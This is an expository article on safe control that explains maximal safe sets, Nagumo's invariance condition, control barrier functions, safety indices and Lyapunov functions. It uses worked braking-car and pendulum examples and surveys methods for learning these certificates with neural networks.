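# How safe sets and feasible sets are represented in learning-based safe control

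## Constraints, invariance and the largest safe set

Safe control is the branch of control engineering that deals with machines that must never enter certain conditions, such as a car hitting a wall or an aircraft coming too close to another. A machine can be within every limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car driving fast towards stopped traffic. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can put the car in a position where braking can no longer prevent one. The controller therefore needs a description of the states from which it can avoid the forbidden conditions indefinitely, as well as a list of the conditions themselves. For most machines of practical interest, nobody can write that description by hand. Much recent work tries to learn it from data or simulation instead, and the methods differ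 in the kind of mathematical object they learn.

The *state* x is the list of numbers that, together with future controls, determines what the machine does next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The *dynamics*, written ẋ = f(x, u), give the rate at which the state changes when the controller applies the control u. *Control limits* restrict u to a set U, since a motor has a maximum torque and a brake has a maximum force. A *policy* π is a rule that assigns a control to each state, u = π(x).

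Engineers use the word "safe" for three different sets of states. The *constraint set* contains the states that break no safety limit at this moment. It is described by a safety margin ℓ(x), which is non-negative exactly when x is in the set (some authors flip the sign). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a wingman aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader, so ℓ is the distance between them minus 30. A wingman at just over 30 metres is in the constraint set even if it is closing too fast to turn away. The states outside the constraint set form the *failure set*.

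A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some control can keep the system in the set forever. If such a set lies inside the constraint set, a system that starts there never has to violate a constraint. There are usually many of these sets, and some contain only one state, such as a car parked with the handbrake on.

The *maximal safe set* contains all states from which some control keeps the system in the constraint set forever. Hobbs and colleagues call it the viability kernel. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues call it the maximal control invariant set in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. In reinforcement learning, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it the maximum feasible region in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

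### A car braking before a wall

As an example, a car drives along a straight road that ends at a wall. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall in metres and its speed v towards the wall in metres per second. The control u is the braking deceleration, which is at most 5 m/s². The dynamics are ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u. The only safety limit is that the car must not hit the wall, so ℓ = d and the constraint set is every state with d ≥ 0.

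Suppose the driver brakes as hard as possible from speed v. The car stops after v/5 seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/5 = v²/10 metres, and no gentler use of the brakes stops it in less. The car can therefore stay safe exactly when

d ≥ v²/10.

A car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it is 8 m from the wall and approaching at 10 m/s, it violates no constraint, but even with full braking it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. This state is therefore in the constraint set but outside the maximal safe set. Hobbs and colleagues work the same problem with a maximum acceleration of 1, which gives the safety condition d ≥ v²/2, where d is the distance to the wall and v is the speed toward it. They call the states that are in the constraint set but outside the maximal safe set inevitable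 collision states. When the car is standing still or backing away, there are no such states, and d ≥ 0 is enough.

Smaller control invariant sets are easy to find. For example, an engineer might assume only 2.5 m/s² of braking. The states with d ≥ v²/5 then form a control invariant set, but this set excludes the state at 15 m and 10 m/s, from which the car could stop with 5 m to spare. Such a description is *conservative*, meaning it labels some safe states unsafe.

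A controller that uses none of these sets and only looks a short way ahead before each action can fail to prevent a violation, as Yang and colleagues show in an emergency braking task. They used model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. With a horizon of five steps and no condition on where the plan had to end, the controller optimized its objective until the violation came within the horizon, when even the hardest braking could no longer prevent it. A long enough horizon removes the problem. For the car above, v/5 seconds is enough because that is the full stopping time, but for a more complicated machine the required horizon is seldom obvious.

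### Nagumo's boundary condition

Checking invariance by simulating every trajectory for all time is hopeless. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found a test that needs no trajectories. A trajectory can leave a closed set only through its boundary, so it is enough to look there. In words, a closed set is invariant if and only if, at every point of its boundary, the velocity of the system points into the set or runs along the boundary. To put this as a formula, write the set as all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function whose gradient ∇h is nowhere zero on the boundary, and let the system follow a policy π under which each starting state has only one future. The set is then invariant if and only if

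∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0.

The left side is ḣ, the rate at which h changes along the trajectory. On the boundary, where h is zero, the inequality means that h is not decreasing.

For the closing car, h = d − v²/10, so ḣ = v(u/5 − 1). Under full braking (u = 5), ḣ is zero, and a car on the boundary follows the curve d = v²/10 until it stops at the wall. With any weaker braking, ḣ is negative and the car leaves the set. For the constraint set itself, h = d and ḣ = −v, which is negative for every closing car and does not depend on u. Braking affects distance only by first changing speed, so no policy can make the constraint set invariant.

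Without the requirement on the gradient, the test can pass even when the system leaves the set. The function d³ describes the same constraint set as d, but its rate of change at the wall is 3d² × (−v) = 0, so the inequality holds even though the car crashes. Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020), in *Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets*, warn of related problems where the boundary is not smooth or several constraints apply at once. Wabersich and colleagues add that the theorem has no general counterpart for systems that move in discrete steps. A single step can carry the state from well inside the set to outside it without landing on the boundary.

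Mathematicians rediscovered the result more than once. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, name Bony and Brezis, around the 1970s, and suspect that the inventors of barrier certificates did it again in the 2000s. (Barrier functions, in their current form, extend the inequality from the boundary to the whole set.)

Nagumo's system had no controls to choose. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed with several collaborators, supplied the choice. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, had economies and living populations in mind, systems which need not optimise anything but have to stay within bounds to survive. In their setting each state comes with a whole set of possible velocities. Their viability theorem holds under conditions of continuity and convexity: from every state of a closed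 set some trajectory stays in the set if and only if, at every point, at least one available velocity points inward or along the boundary. For a control system with a smooth boundary this becomes

max over u in U of ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0.

This condition depends only on the set, the dynamics and the control limits, not on any particular policy. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) apply the theory to engineering problems, including the safe flight envelope of a landing aircraft.

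Control engineers had meanwhile been working on the same question. *Infinite Time Reachability* (1972) is an early treatment of how feedback can keep a state in a given region forever. Blanchini's survey "Set invariance in control" (*Automatica*, 1999) is still a common starting point. Ghorbal and Sogokon refer readers to it for the history, and *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) cites it.

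### Why there is a largest safe set

The union of two control invariant sets is also control invariant. Any state in the union lies in at least one of the sets, and some control keeps the system in that set forever, and hence in the union. The same argument works for infinitely many sets. The union of all control invariant sets inside the constraint set is therefore itself a control invariant set inside the constraint set, and it contains all the others. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) notes that unions also preserve invariance when the system is subject to disturbances and the control must withstand all of them.

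This union equals the maximal safe set defined earlier. If some control keeps the system within the constraint set forever from a given state, the states along the resulting trajectory form a control invariant set, because the system can continue along the trajectory from each of them. The starting state therefore belongs to the union.

The intersection of two control invariant sets may not be control invariant. Suppose a car heading for a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right. One control invariant set could contain the approach and the left-hand route, and another could contain the approach and the right-hand route. Their intersection contains only the approach, and no control can keep a moving car there.

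A largest set may also fail to exist if only sets of certain shapes are allowed. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) makes this point about ellipsoids, among other families. Ellipsoids are convenient because a matrix and a centre describe one completely. But the union of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so there may be no largest control invariant ellipsoid. There may instead be several candidates, each extending further than the others in some direction, and the engineer has to choose between them on other grounds. The same presumably holds for the sets that a neural network of fixed size can represent.

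### What a safety filter does with the set

Control invariant sets are mainly used in *safety filters*. A safety filter sits between the controller and the machine, checks each proposed action, and changes any that would take the system out of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues use the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System as their opening example. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a person, but it could also be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify, and engineers would not have to verify the filter again each time they retrained the network.

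The simplest filter needs a set and a policy that keeps the system in it. In the interior of the set, the filter passes every admissible action through. At the boundary it switches to the safe policy, and by Nagumo's condition the system stays inside. Less intrusive filters make the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the system in the set. For example, suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the filter acts every tenth of a second, and the controller proposes no braking. By the next step the car would be 9.5 m from the wall and still at 10 m/s, half a metre short of the distance it needs to stop. A switching filter would apply the full 5 m/s² of braking. A filter that makes the smallest change would brake at about 2.5 m/s², which puts the car almost exactly on the boundary, and from then on only full braking would keep it in the set.

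How often a filter intervenes depends heavily on the size of its safe set. Wabersich and colleagues compared several filters on an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass that a motor balances on top of a 1 m rod, using proposed controls that deliberately drove it towards its limits. The filters with the largest safe sets altered the proposed controls least. A simple switching filter, whose safe set covered only a small part of the constraint set, kept the pendulum safe but made the motor chatter back and forth. They also tested an ideal filter that was given every future proposal in advance, which is impossible in practice because proposals arrive one at a time. This filter intervened early and then passed everything through from 1.8 seconds onwards.

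### What may be learned

Learning can enter this scheme in several places, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

Engineers may learn the dynamics, and Wabersich and colleagues review filters that use data to correct a rough physical model, with or without bounds on the remaining error. If the learned dynamics are wrong, the safe set computed from them is that of a different system. Suppose the modelled braking deceleration is 5 m/s², but on a wet road the car achieves only 4 m/s². The true boundary is then d = v²/8, so at 10 m/s the car needs 12.5 m to stop, but a filter using the faulty model lets it come as close as 10 m.

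The learned policy may also limit the size of the safe set, depending on the method. When a sound filter supervises the policy, the policy's mistakes reduce performance but do not compromise safety. Some methods instead define the safe set by what the policy itself achieves, so a poor policy produces a small set.

A third option is to learn the certificate, meaning h or a function that serves the same purpose. Bajcsy and Fisac list value functions and classifiers of safe and unsafe states among the things researchers now train, mostly to handle systems with too many state variables for older numerical methods. Errors near the boundary are dangerous because a state from which failure is unavoidable can receive a positive value, which marks it as safe. Nagumo's condition gives engineers a definite test, though in principle they must apply it at every point on the boundary.

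Finally, the constraint itself may have to be learned from data. Distance to a wall is easy to measure, but many hazards can't be written as a formula. Bajcsy and Fisac imagine a chatbot that helps a child prepare food and must not steer the child towards putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Nobody could list all hazards of that kind in advance. Errors in the learned constraint are hard to detect using the method itself, because a set can satisfy every invariance condition and still contain a hazard that the constraint omits.

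### Why the set needs a compact description

The car's safe set can be written in one line because the best emergency manoeuvre is obvious and its trajectory has a simple formula. Few systems have both properties. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems subject to a class of non-convex constraints* (2019) describes exact computation of the maximal invariant set as still an open problem for general nonlinear systems, and even for linear systems with general non-convex constraints. Linear systems with simpler constraints are more tractable. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes a growing sequence of sets, where the k-th contains, roughly, the states that the control can steer to a target within k steps. Each set is control invariant, so the engineer can stop at any point and have a valid set. If the constraint set is closed and bounded, the sequence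 tends to the maximal control invariant set.

Listing the states also becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. For the pendulum, which has two, Wabersich and colleagues computed an approximation on a grid of 101 by 201 points, or about 20,000 in total, which took about a minute on a laptop. A drone needs six variables for position and velocity alone. At 100 points per variable, that grid has 10¹² points and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per point. Adding orientation and rotation rates brings the total to twelve variables and 10²⁴ points. If the state is a camera image, the grid is far larger still.

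The description therefore has to be far smaller than the set it describes. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of description. An explicit description is a function h whose sign at x shows whether x is in the set. An implicit one is a procedure, such as simulating an emergency manoeuvre from x to see whether it ends safely. A neural network with a hundred thousand weights takes up less than a megabyte and returns a value of h for any state, including states unlike anything in its training data. But the network is only an approximation, and if it classifies even a small patch of states from which failure is unavoidable as safe, the set is no longer control invariant, however accurate the network is elsewhere.

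## Barrier functions and safety indices

Nagumo's condition constrains the system only at the boundary of the set, so a filter that uses nothing else stays idle until the last moment and then switches abruptly to the safe policy. A control barrier function, or CBF, spreads the condition over the whole set. Well inside the set h may fall quickly, but the closer it comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, call a smooth function h a CBF if, at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed control u satisfies

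∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is again ḣ. On the right, α is a *class-K function*, meaning it is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Simple choices are α(h) = h and α(h) = 5h. At the boundary the right side is zero, so the inequality reduces to Nagumo's. Never letting h fall would also keep the machine safe, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is too restrictive, because the machine could then never move closer to the boundary, even when its task requires it.

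The case α(h) = h shows why the inequality is enough. Here h falls at a rate of at most h, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−t), which never becomes negative. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* that this kind of proof needs no condition on the gradient of h, provided α is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded near zero. The function d³, which passed Nagumo's test although the car crashed, fails this one. Its rate of change is −3d²v, and no Lipschitz α satisfies the inequality close to the wall, because d³ shrinks faster than d².

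### The quadratic program

The main advantage of a CBF is that the filter can check an action using only the value of h, its gradient and the dynamics at the current state. It does not need to simulate future states, because if the inequality holds throughout the set, the system stays in the set. The check also does not depend on how the action was chosen, so the same h works with any controller.

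For many machines the dynamics have the *control-affine* form ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u, in which the control enters linearly. The car is one of them. The CBF inequality is then linear in u, and the filter finds the nearest safe action to a proposal u_prop by solving

minimise ‖u − u_prop‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x) · (f₀(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

When the control limits are also linear, this is a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard solvers can solve small quadratic programs quickly enough to run at every control step.

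For the car approaching the wall, take h = d − v²/10. Its rate of change is ḣ = v(u/5 − 1). Full braking makes this zero, and zero is at least −α(h) wherever h ≥ 0, so h is a CBF for any choice of α. With α(h) = h, the inequality becomes

u ≥ 5(1 − h/v).

At d = 12 m and v = 10 m/s, h is 2 and the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s². It leaves the driver's braking unchanged at 4.5 m/s², but would raise braking of 1 m/s² to 4 m/s².

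The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 10 m/s with α(h) = h, it first requires braking 20 m from the wall. This distance falls to 12 m with α(h) = 5h and rises to 60 m with α(h) = 0.2h. All three keep the car in the same set. A steeper α lets the driver go longer without intervention, but it leaves less room for errors in the measured speed or for the delay between control steps.

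The program minimizes only the current change to the proposed control, so the total change over the whole trajectory may not be the smallest possible. Garg and colleagues call such controls myopic. The ideal pendulum filter of the previous section avoided this weakness because it had access to all future proposals.

### A one-second gap

A simpler rule is to stay at least one second away from the wall at the current speed, which gives h = d − v. This rule looks cautious at speeds up to 10 m/s. The stopping distance v²/10 is then no greater than v, so the car can still stop in time from every state in the set.

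Even so, the set is not control invariant. Since ḣ = u − v, a car on the boundary must brake at u ≥ v to stay in the set, and the brakes cannot do this above 5 m/s. For example, a car 8 m from the wall at 8 m/s can stop with 1.6 m to spare under full braking, but it leaves the set on the way. After half a second it is 4.6 m from the wall at 5.5 m/s, and it re-enters the set 1.2 seconds after braking begins. Changing α does not help, because α(0) = 0 for every choice. So d − v is a CBF only if something else keeps the car below 5 m/s. Above 10 m/s, the set also contains states from which the car cannot avoid a crash.

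With a gap of T seconds, the set is invariant up to 5T m/s, so a longer gap covers higher speeds but makes the rule more conservative. Covering speeds up to 30 m/s requires a gap of 6 seconds, which is 180 m at that speed, although the car needs only 90 m to stop.

*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem for a point mass with limited acceleration and no limit on speed. It finds that the only valid rule of this linear form is the one that forbids any movement towards the obstacle. If acceleration were unlimited, nearly any smooth function would work, as long as the control affects its rate of change. According to So and colleagues, this is why much work on CBFs ignores the limits.

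### High-order barriers

The distance d can't serve as a CBF for the car because ḋ = −v doesn't contain the control u, which first appears in the second derivative. A function's *relative degree* is the number of times one must differentiate it before the control appears, so d has relative degree two, as position limits generally do when the control is a force.

*High-order CBFs* are a general recipe for such cases. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, in *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions*, start from the constraint function, ψ₀ = ℓ, and build a chain

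ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + α₁(ψ₀), ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁), …

until the control appears. The filter then requires the last function in the chain to be non-negative. If the system starts where all the earlier ones are non-negative, they stay so, and hence so does ℓ.

For the car, ψ₀ = d and α₁(d) = d give ψ₁ = d − v, which is the one-second gap again. The recipe produces a candidate mechanically, but control limits can still make it invalid. Choosing α₁(d) = √(10d) instead fixes this, because the condition ψ₁ ≥ 0 becomes v ≤ √(10d), which is the exact stopping curve d ≥ v²/10. (The square root has infinite slope at d = 0, so the recipe's smoothness conditions fail at the wall itself.) In this example, α₁ is the only part of the construction that accounts for the brakes. If no one can write down a machine's stopping curve, α₁ has to be found by search or learning, and Xiao and colleagues' tutorial is largely about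 how to do that.

### The safety index

Liu and Tomizuka (2014) arrived at a similar construction, the *safety index*. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes its general form as the safety margin plus multiples of its time derivatives, ℓ + k₁ℓ̇ + k₂ℓ̈ + …, where the relative degree determines how many derivatives are needed. For the car this is d − k₁v, which is zero when the gap is k₁ seconds at the current speed.

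The condition on the control is different from a CBF's. Writing I for the index (with positive values safe) and I′ for its value after one time step, the action must satisfy

I′ > min(I + η, 0),

where η is a small positive number. Inside the set the controller may do anything that keeps the next state inside. There is no gradual slowing as the boundary approaches. Outside the set the index has to rise by at least η per step until the system is back. An index is valid only if every state has an action that achieves this.

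Ma and colleagues use a more flexible version for obstacle avoidance, in which d is the distance to the obstacle and d_min the smallest permitted distance:

I = dⁿ − d_minⁿ + kḋ − σ.

The designer, or a learning algorithm, chooses n, k and σ. For the braking car with d_min = σ = 0, choosing n = ½ and k = 1/√10 again gives the exact stopping curve. This three-parameter family therefore contains the car's maximal safe set, but there is no reason to expect the same for a walking robot.

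### When the quadratic program has no solution

If h is not a valid CBF under the control limits, the quadratic program will have no solution at some state. With h = d − v and α(h) = h, the car must brake at 2v − d or harder. At 9 m and 8 m/s that is 7 m/s², which exceeds the car's braking limit, so the program has no solution. The engineer could fall back on full braking, which is the best action for this car. For an aircraft or a legged robot, the least bad action is often unclear, and the CBF's guarantee no longer holds under any fallback. Several barriers can also conflict, for example when one requires steering left and another requires steering right.

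In adaptive cruise control, engineers have solved the problem by adding the minimum braking distance, the term v²/10, to the constraint. Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2023), in *Learning Feasibility Constraints for Control Barrier Functions*, argue that this does not scale well to systems with many state variables, and propose learning the missing constraint instead. Their method samples states near each type of obstacle, solves the quadratic program from each state for one or more steps ahead, and labels the state by whether a solution exists. A classifier learns the surface that separates feasible from infeasible states, and the filter enforces that surface as one more high-order CBF.

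In the one-second gap example, the program has a solution when 2v − d ≤ 5, so a perfect classifier would add the condition d ≥ 2v − 5. For speeds up to 10 m/s, the two conditions together describe a control invariant set, because full braking keeps the car within both. At 10 m/s the combined rule requires 15 m, while the car needs only 10 m. A real classifier only approximates the dividing surface, and if it labels an infeasible state as feasible, the original problem returns.

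### Learning a barrier from labelled states

A neural network can represent h. Training samples many states and penalizes the network wherever it gives a positive value to a failure state or violates the CBF inequality. Eliminating the penalty does not guarantee a useful h, as So and colleagues show by constructing functions that incur no penalty but are negative everywhere, so the set they certify is empty.

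The usual remedy is to give the network a list of states that it must label safe, but this requires knowing in advance which states can be kept safe. If the list includes the car's state at 8 m and 10 m/s because no failure has occurred there yet, no valid CBF can satisfy it, and fitting that label makes the network violate the inequality somewhere. If the list is too short, the learned safe set may be valid but smaller than necessary. A reachability computation could supply the largest correct list, but So and colleagues observe that its solution is already a CBF, so there would be no need to learn one.

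Robey and colleagues learn a control barrier function (CBF) from expert demonstrations. Their method assumes known dynamics and a set of states and actions recorded during safe behaviour, such as a human driving without collisions. They draw a small ball around each recorded state and look for a barrier within the union of these balls. They surround this region with a thin layer of artificial samples that serve as negative examples, so the expert never has to demonstrate unsafe behaviour. The network must be clearly positive on the expert's states and clearly negative on the layer. It must also satisfy the CBF inequality at each recorded state, and the expert's action there can show that the inequality is met.

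This method is distinctive because it extends the conditions from the samples to the states between them. Suppose h changes by at most 2 per metre and is at most −0.1 at every sample in the layer. If every point in the layer is within 4 cm of a sample, h can rise by at most 0.08 from its value at the nearest sample, so it is negative throughout the layer. A similar argument covers the CBF inequality. Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions explicitly on a two-dimensional problem. They also tried the method on two drones avoiding each other, once with a known CBF as the expert and once with people playing a video game.

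The two requirements are hard to satisfy together, however, because the function has to drop from clearly positive to clearly negative across a thin layer while changing slowly everywhere. If the margins are too large, no function meets all the conditions, or the certified set becomes very small. The method also treats any safe state the expert never came near as unsafe. A follow-up, *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021), allows for bounded errors in the dynamics and measurements, and tests the method on camera images in the driving simulator CARLA.

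### Searching for counterexamples

Another approach alternates between finding where the current candidate h fails and repairing it. Each round searches for the state where even the best allowed control falls furthest short of the inequality, then changes h to fix the failure there. If the starting candidate were d − v for speeds up to 10 m/s, the search would find the state with d = 10 m and v = 10 m/s, where the inequality requires braking of 10 m/s² but the brakes can deliver only 5 m/s². Training would then lower h at that state until the set no longer included it.

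This brings the control limits directly into the training. So and colleagues raise two objections to an earlier method of this kind. First, the alternating search can be brittle in practice. Second, the method rewards large sets, since otherwise the easiest repair is always to shrink the set. But that reward still favors a larger set even when h is already the best possible CBF, so the designer has to trade size against correctness.

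### Turning a policy into a barrier

So and colleagues avoid both the labels and the search. They take any policy π, however mediocre, and define

V^π(x) = the smallest value of ℓ along the future trajectory from x under π.

V^π is a CBF because it never decreases under π. As time passes, the minimum is taken over fewer moments, and removing moments can't make it smaller. The CBF inequality therefore holds for every α, with π(x) as the control that satisfies it, and π already obeys the control limits. For the car under full braking, the distance is smallest when the car stops, so V^π = d − v²/10. If the policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², V^π = d − v²/5, and the safe set is smaller.

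Learning V^π requires only simulation. The method runs the policy from many starting states and records the worst margin along each run and the final state. It then trains a network so that the value at the starting state equals the smaller of the worst margin and the value at the final state. A network could satisfy this rule by outputting the same very low value everywhere. To prevent this, So and colleagues discount distant moments early in training and gradually remove the discount.

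A poor policy gives a small safe set, but the procedure can be repeated with the filter built from V^π as the new policy. The new policy's value function then gives a new barrier. So et al. prove that the filter's safe set is at least as large as the old policy's, and they hope it will be larger. On the point mass, two rounds covered almost the whole maximal safe set. They also applied the method to a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables and to a pair of real quadcopters. The theorem applies to the exact V^π, but the filter uses a network that approximates it.

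### Learning the certificate and the policy together

A certificate and a safe policy are each easier to learn when the other is available. Ma and colleagues start with neither, and adjust the safety index's parameters n, k and σ while reinforcement learning trains a policy to satisfy it. A separate network learns how heavily to penalise violations in each state, and its penalty grows large where no action can satisfy the index. Such states are a sign that the index is wrong, so the algorithm changes n, k and σ to reduce the violations. The index changes more slowly than the policy and the penalty, which gives the policy time to adapt to it.

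They compared the method with others on six tasks from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robots that must reach goals or push boxes among obstacles, with five training runs per task. Only the policy trained with the learned index ended with no constraint violations, though it had many violations during training. The plain distance to the obstacle was the worst index, as the braking car example would suggest. A hand-designed index failed in the tasks with larger obstacles. The learned index reduced reward somewhat in the goal-reaching tasks.

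Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, also try to avoid those accidents. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a safe but useless policy and no model of the system. It then repeatedly collects data near the current policy, fits several neural networks that predict the next state, trains a barrier h, and improves the policy as far as the barrier allows. The formula for h makes it positive at the starting state and negative on every state that the user has marked as unsafe, whatever the network's weights. Training therefore only has to ensure that, from every state with h ≥ 0, all the predicted next states also have h ≥ 0. A random search maintains a collection of states that come closest to violating this condition, and training concentrates on them. During exploration, the algorithm checks noisy actions against the predictions and, if none is acceptable, uses the certified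 policy's own action.

The four test tasks had only two to four state variables, but in three of them the best behaviour was close to the safety limit. In one, a cart had to move as far as possible to one side without tipping its pole by more than about 11 degrees or passing the end of the track. Luo and Ma ran each method four times per task, and CRABS had no violations in any run. The four existing reinforcement learning methods they tested produced at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum, and several hundred on harder tasks. Two of those methods had also received 40,000 steps of earlier data, some of it unsafe, which the count left out. Learning h mattered, since a version of CRABS with a hand-made barrier had many violations and earned little reward.

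Safety reduced the reward somewhat, since an ordinary method that ignores it earned the most on both cart tasks. Sixteen runs without an accident also do not prove that the method is safe. The argument for safety assumes that the true next state always lies within the range of the predictions, and Luo and Ma acknowledge that their group of networks only approximately meets this condition. They chose small systems partly because accurate prediction gets much harder as the number of state variables grows.

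### State-action barriers

With a learned h, the filter still needs the dynamics to predict the effect of an action. In discrete time it must also check h at the next state, which is a difficult optimisation problem when h is a neural network. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, therefore learn a function Q(x, u) of the state and action together. Q is a state-action CBF for a set S inside the constraint set if every state in S has an allowed action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 and every such action keeps the state in S.

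Evaluating a CBF h at the next state gives Q. In the earlier example of the car at 10.5 m and 10 m/s, Q is −0.5 without braking, so the filter rejects that action. Braking at 2.5 m/s² raises Q to just above zero. Once a network has learned these values, the filter needs no model of the car. He and colleagues also restrict Q to be quadratic in u, which makes the filter a convex problem that is easy to solve but limits how closely Q can match its true values.

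A stricter training target lets the method tolerate learning errors. The target requires that, from every state in the set, some action leads to a next state that is inside the set by at least a margin λ. If the network's error is at most λ/2 everywhere, and the filter requires a correspondingly larger value of Q, the filter always has a solution and the system never violates a constraint.

They tested this on a pendulum between elastic walls, with an angle limit of 0.15 radians. For training, they computed exact values on a grid of 64,000 state-action pairs and kept the about 40,000 within a chosen range. They started the pendulum from 551 states close to the boundary of the safe set and ran it for 50 steps under three controllers that often broke the limits on their own. The table gives the share of starts from which the pendulum stayed within all limits.

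| Filter | Imitation of predictive control | Approximate dynamic programming | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% |
| Learned CBF, no margin | 63.5% | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| Quadratic state-action CBF, no margin | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% |
| Quadratic state-action CBF, with margin λ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary learned CBF was almost useless here. The starting states were deliberately close to the boundary, where small errors in h matter most. Most of the improvement came from the margin, and the change from h to Q contributed much less. He and colleagues did not test an ordinary CBF with the same margin, so the table doesn't show how well that would have worked. The quadratic filter took about 1 millisecond per step, compared with 2.3 for the ordinary CBF and 38.5 for a predictive controller that also stayed safe from every start.

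In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) no longer assumed known dynamics. They learned Q for a simulated vehicle among four obstacles from a million random samples, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. For comparison, they built a conventional filter by learning a model of the vehicle and then a CBF for that model. From 141 starting states, a simple controller that steered straight for the goal stayed safe in 58% of runs without a filter, 79% with the conventional filter and 100% with the state-action filter. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, the figures were 71%, 79% and 96%. He, Shi and colleagues suspect that the errors of the model and of the CBF added up in the conventional filter.

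The paper gives no error bound for the version of Q in that comparison, which was learned by reinforcement learning. It does prove a guarantee for a version learned from an expert controller, but that version's safe set was smaller because the expert itself drove into an obstacle from some states. The random samples also included states beyond the limits, and collecting those on a real vehicle would have involved the collisions that the filter is meant to prevent.

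## Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

A barrier function keeps a machine inside its safe set but does not bring it anywhere. A drone can satisfy every barrier condition and still drift about forever. Many controllers also have a target, such as a pendulum standing upright or a drone hovering over one spot, and for these an older tool proves safety and convergence together. A *Lyapunov function* V behaves like the energy of a system with friction. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. (This V is unrelated to the V^π of the previous section. Small values are good here, which is the opposite of h.)

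Put the target at x = 0 and suppose that the policy π keeps the system there once it arrives. On a region D around the target, V must satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x in D.

The last inequality is the *decrease condition*. In discrete time, it requires V to decrease at every step. The *region of attraction* is the set of all states from which the system converges to the target. Its exact shape is usually unknown, but we can use V to find parts of it.

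If the states with V(x) ≤ c form a closed and bounded set inside both D and the constraint set, a system that starts in this level set stays there and never violates a constraint. To leave, it would have to pass through a state where V equals c and is not falling, and there is no such state. V also cannot level off at a positive value, because the rate at which V falls has a positive minimum between that value and c, so V would eventually drop below that value. V therefore tends to zero, and the state tends to the target.

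The level set has to fit inside D. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, point out that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not make a system safe, because the system can travel a long way before it comes back. Some papers, such as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025), use a weaker condition that requires only that V never rises. This still makes the level sets invariant, but it does not prove convergence. For example, a frictionless pendulum swings forever even though its energy never rises.

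Every Lyapunov level set also yields a barrier function, h = c − V. V decreases along trajectories, so h increases and the CBF inequality holds for any α. The Lyapunov condition is stronger, because a CBF lets the system stay on the boundary of its safe set indefinitely, where a disturbance could push it out. Under a Lyapunov function, the system moves away from the boundary and back towards the equilibrium.

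### A system with three resting points

Convergence can be too much to ask. Take the scalar system ẋ = −x + x³ with the constraint |x| ≤ 2, and try V = x². Then

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 1. Every level below 1 satisfies the conditions, so all states with |x| < 1 converge to zero. At x = 1 and x = −1 the velocity is zero, so the system stays there forever without breaking the constraint and without reaching the target. Further out it runs away. From x = 1.1 it passes the limit at 2 after about 0.73 seconds.

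The largest safe set is therefore |x| ≤ 1, and the region of attraction is the same interval without its end points. The barrier function h = 1 − x² certifies the whole interval as safe, including the end points, because ḣ = 2x²h is never negative there.

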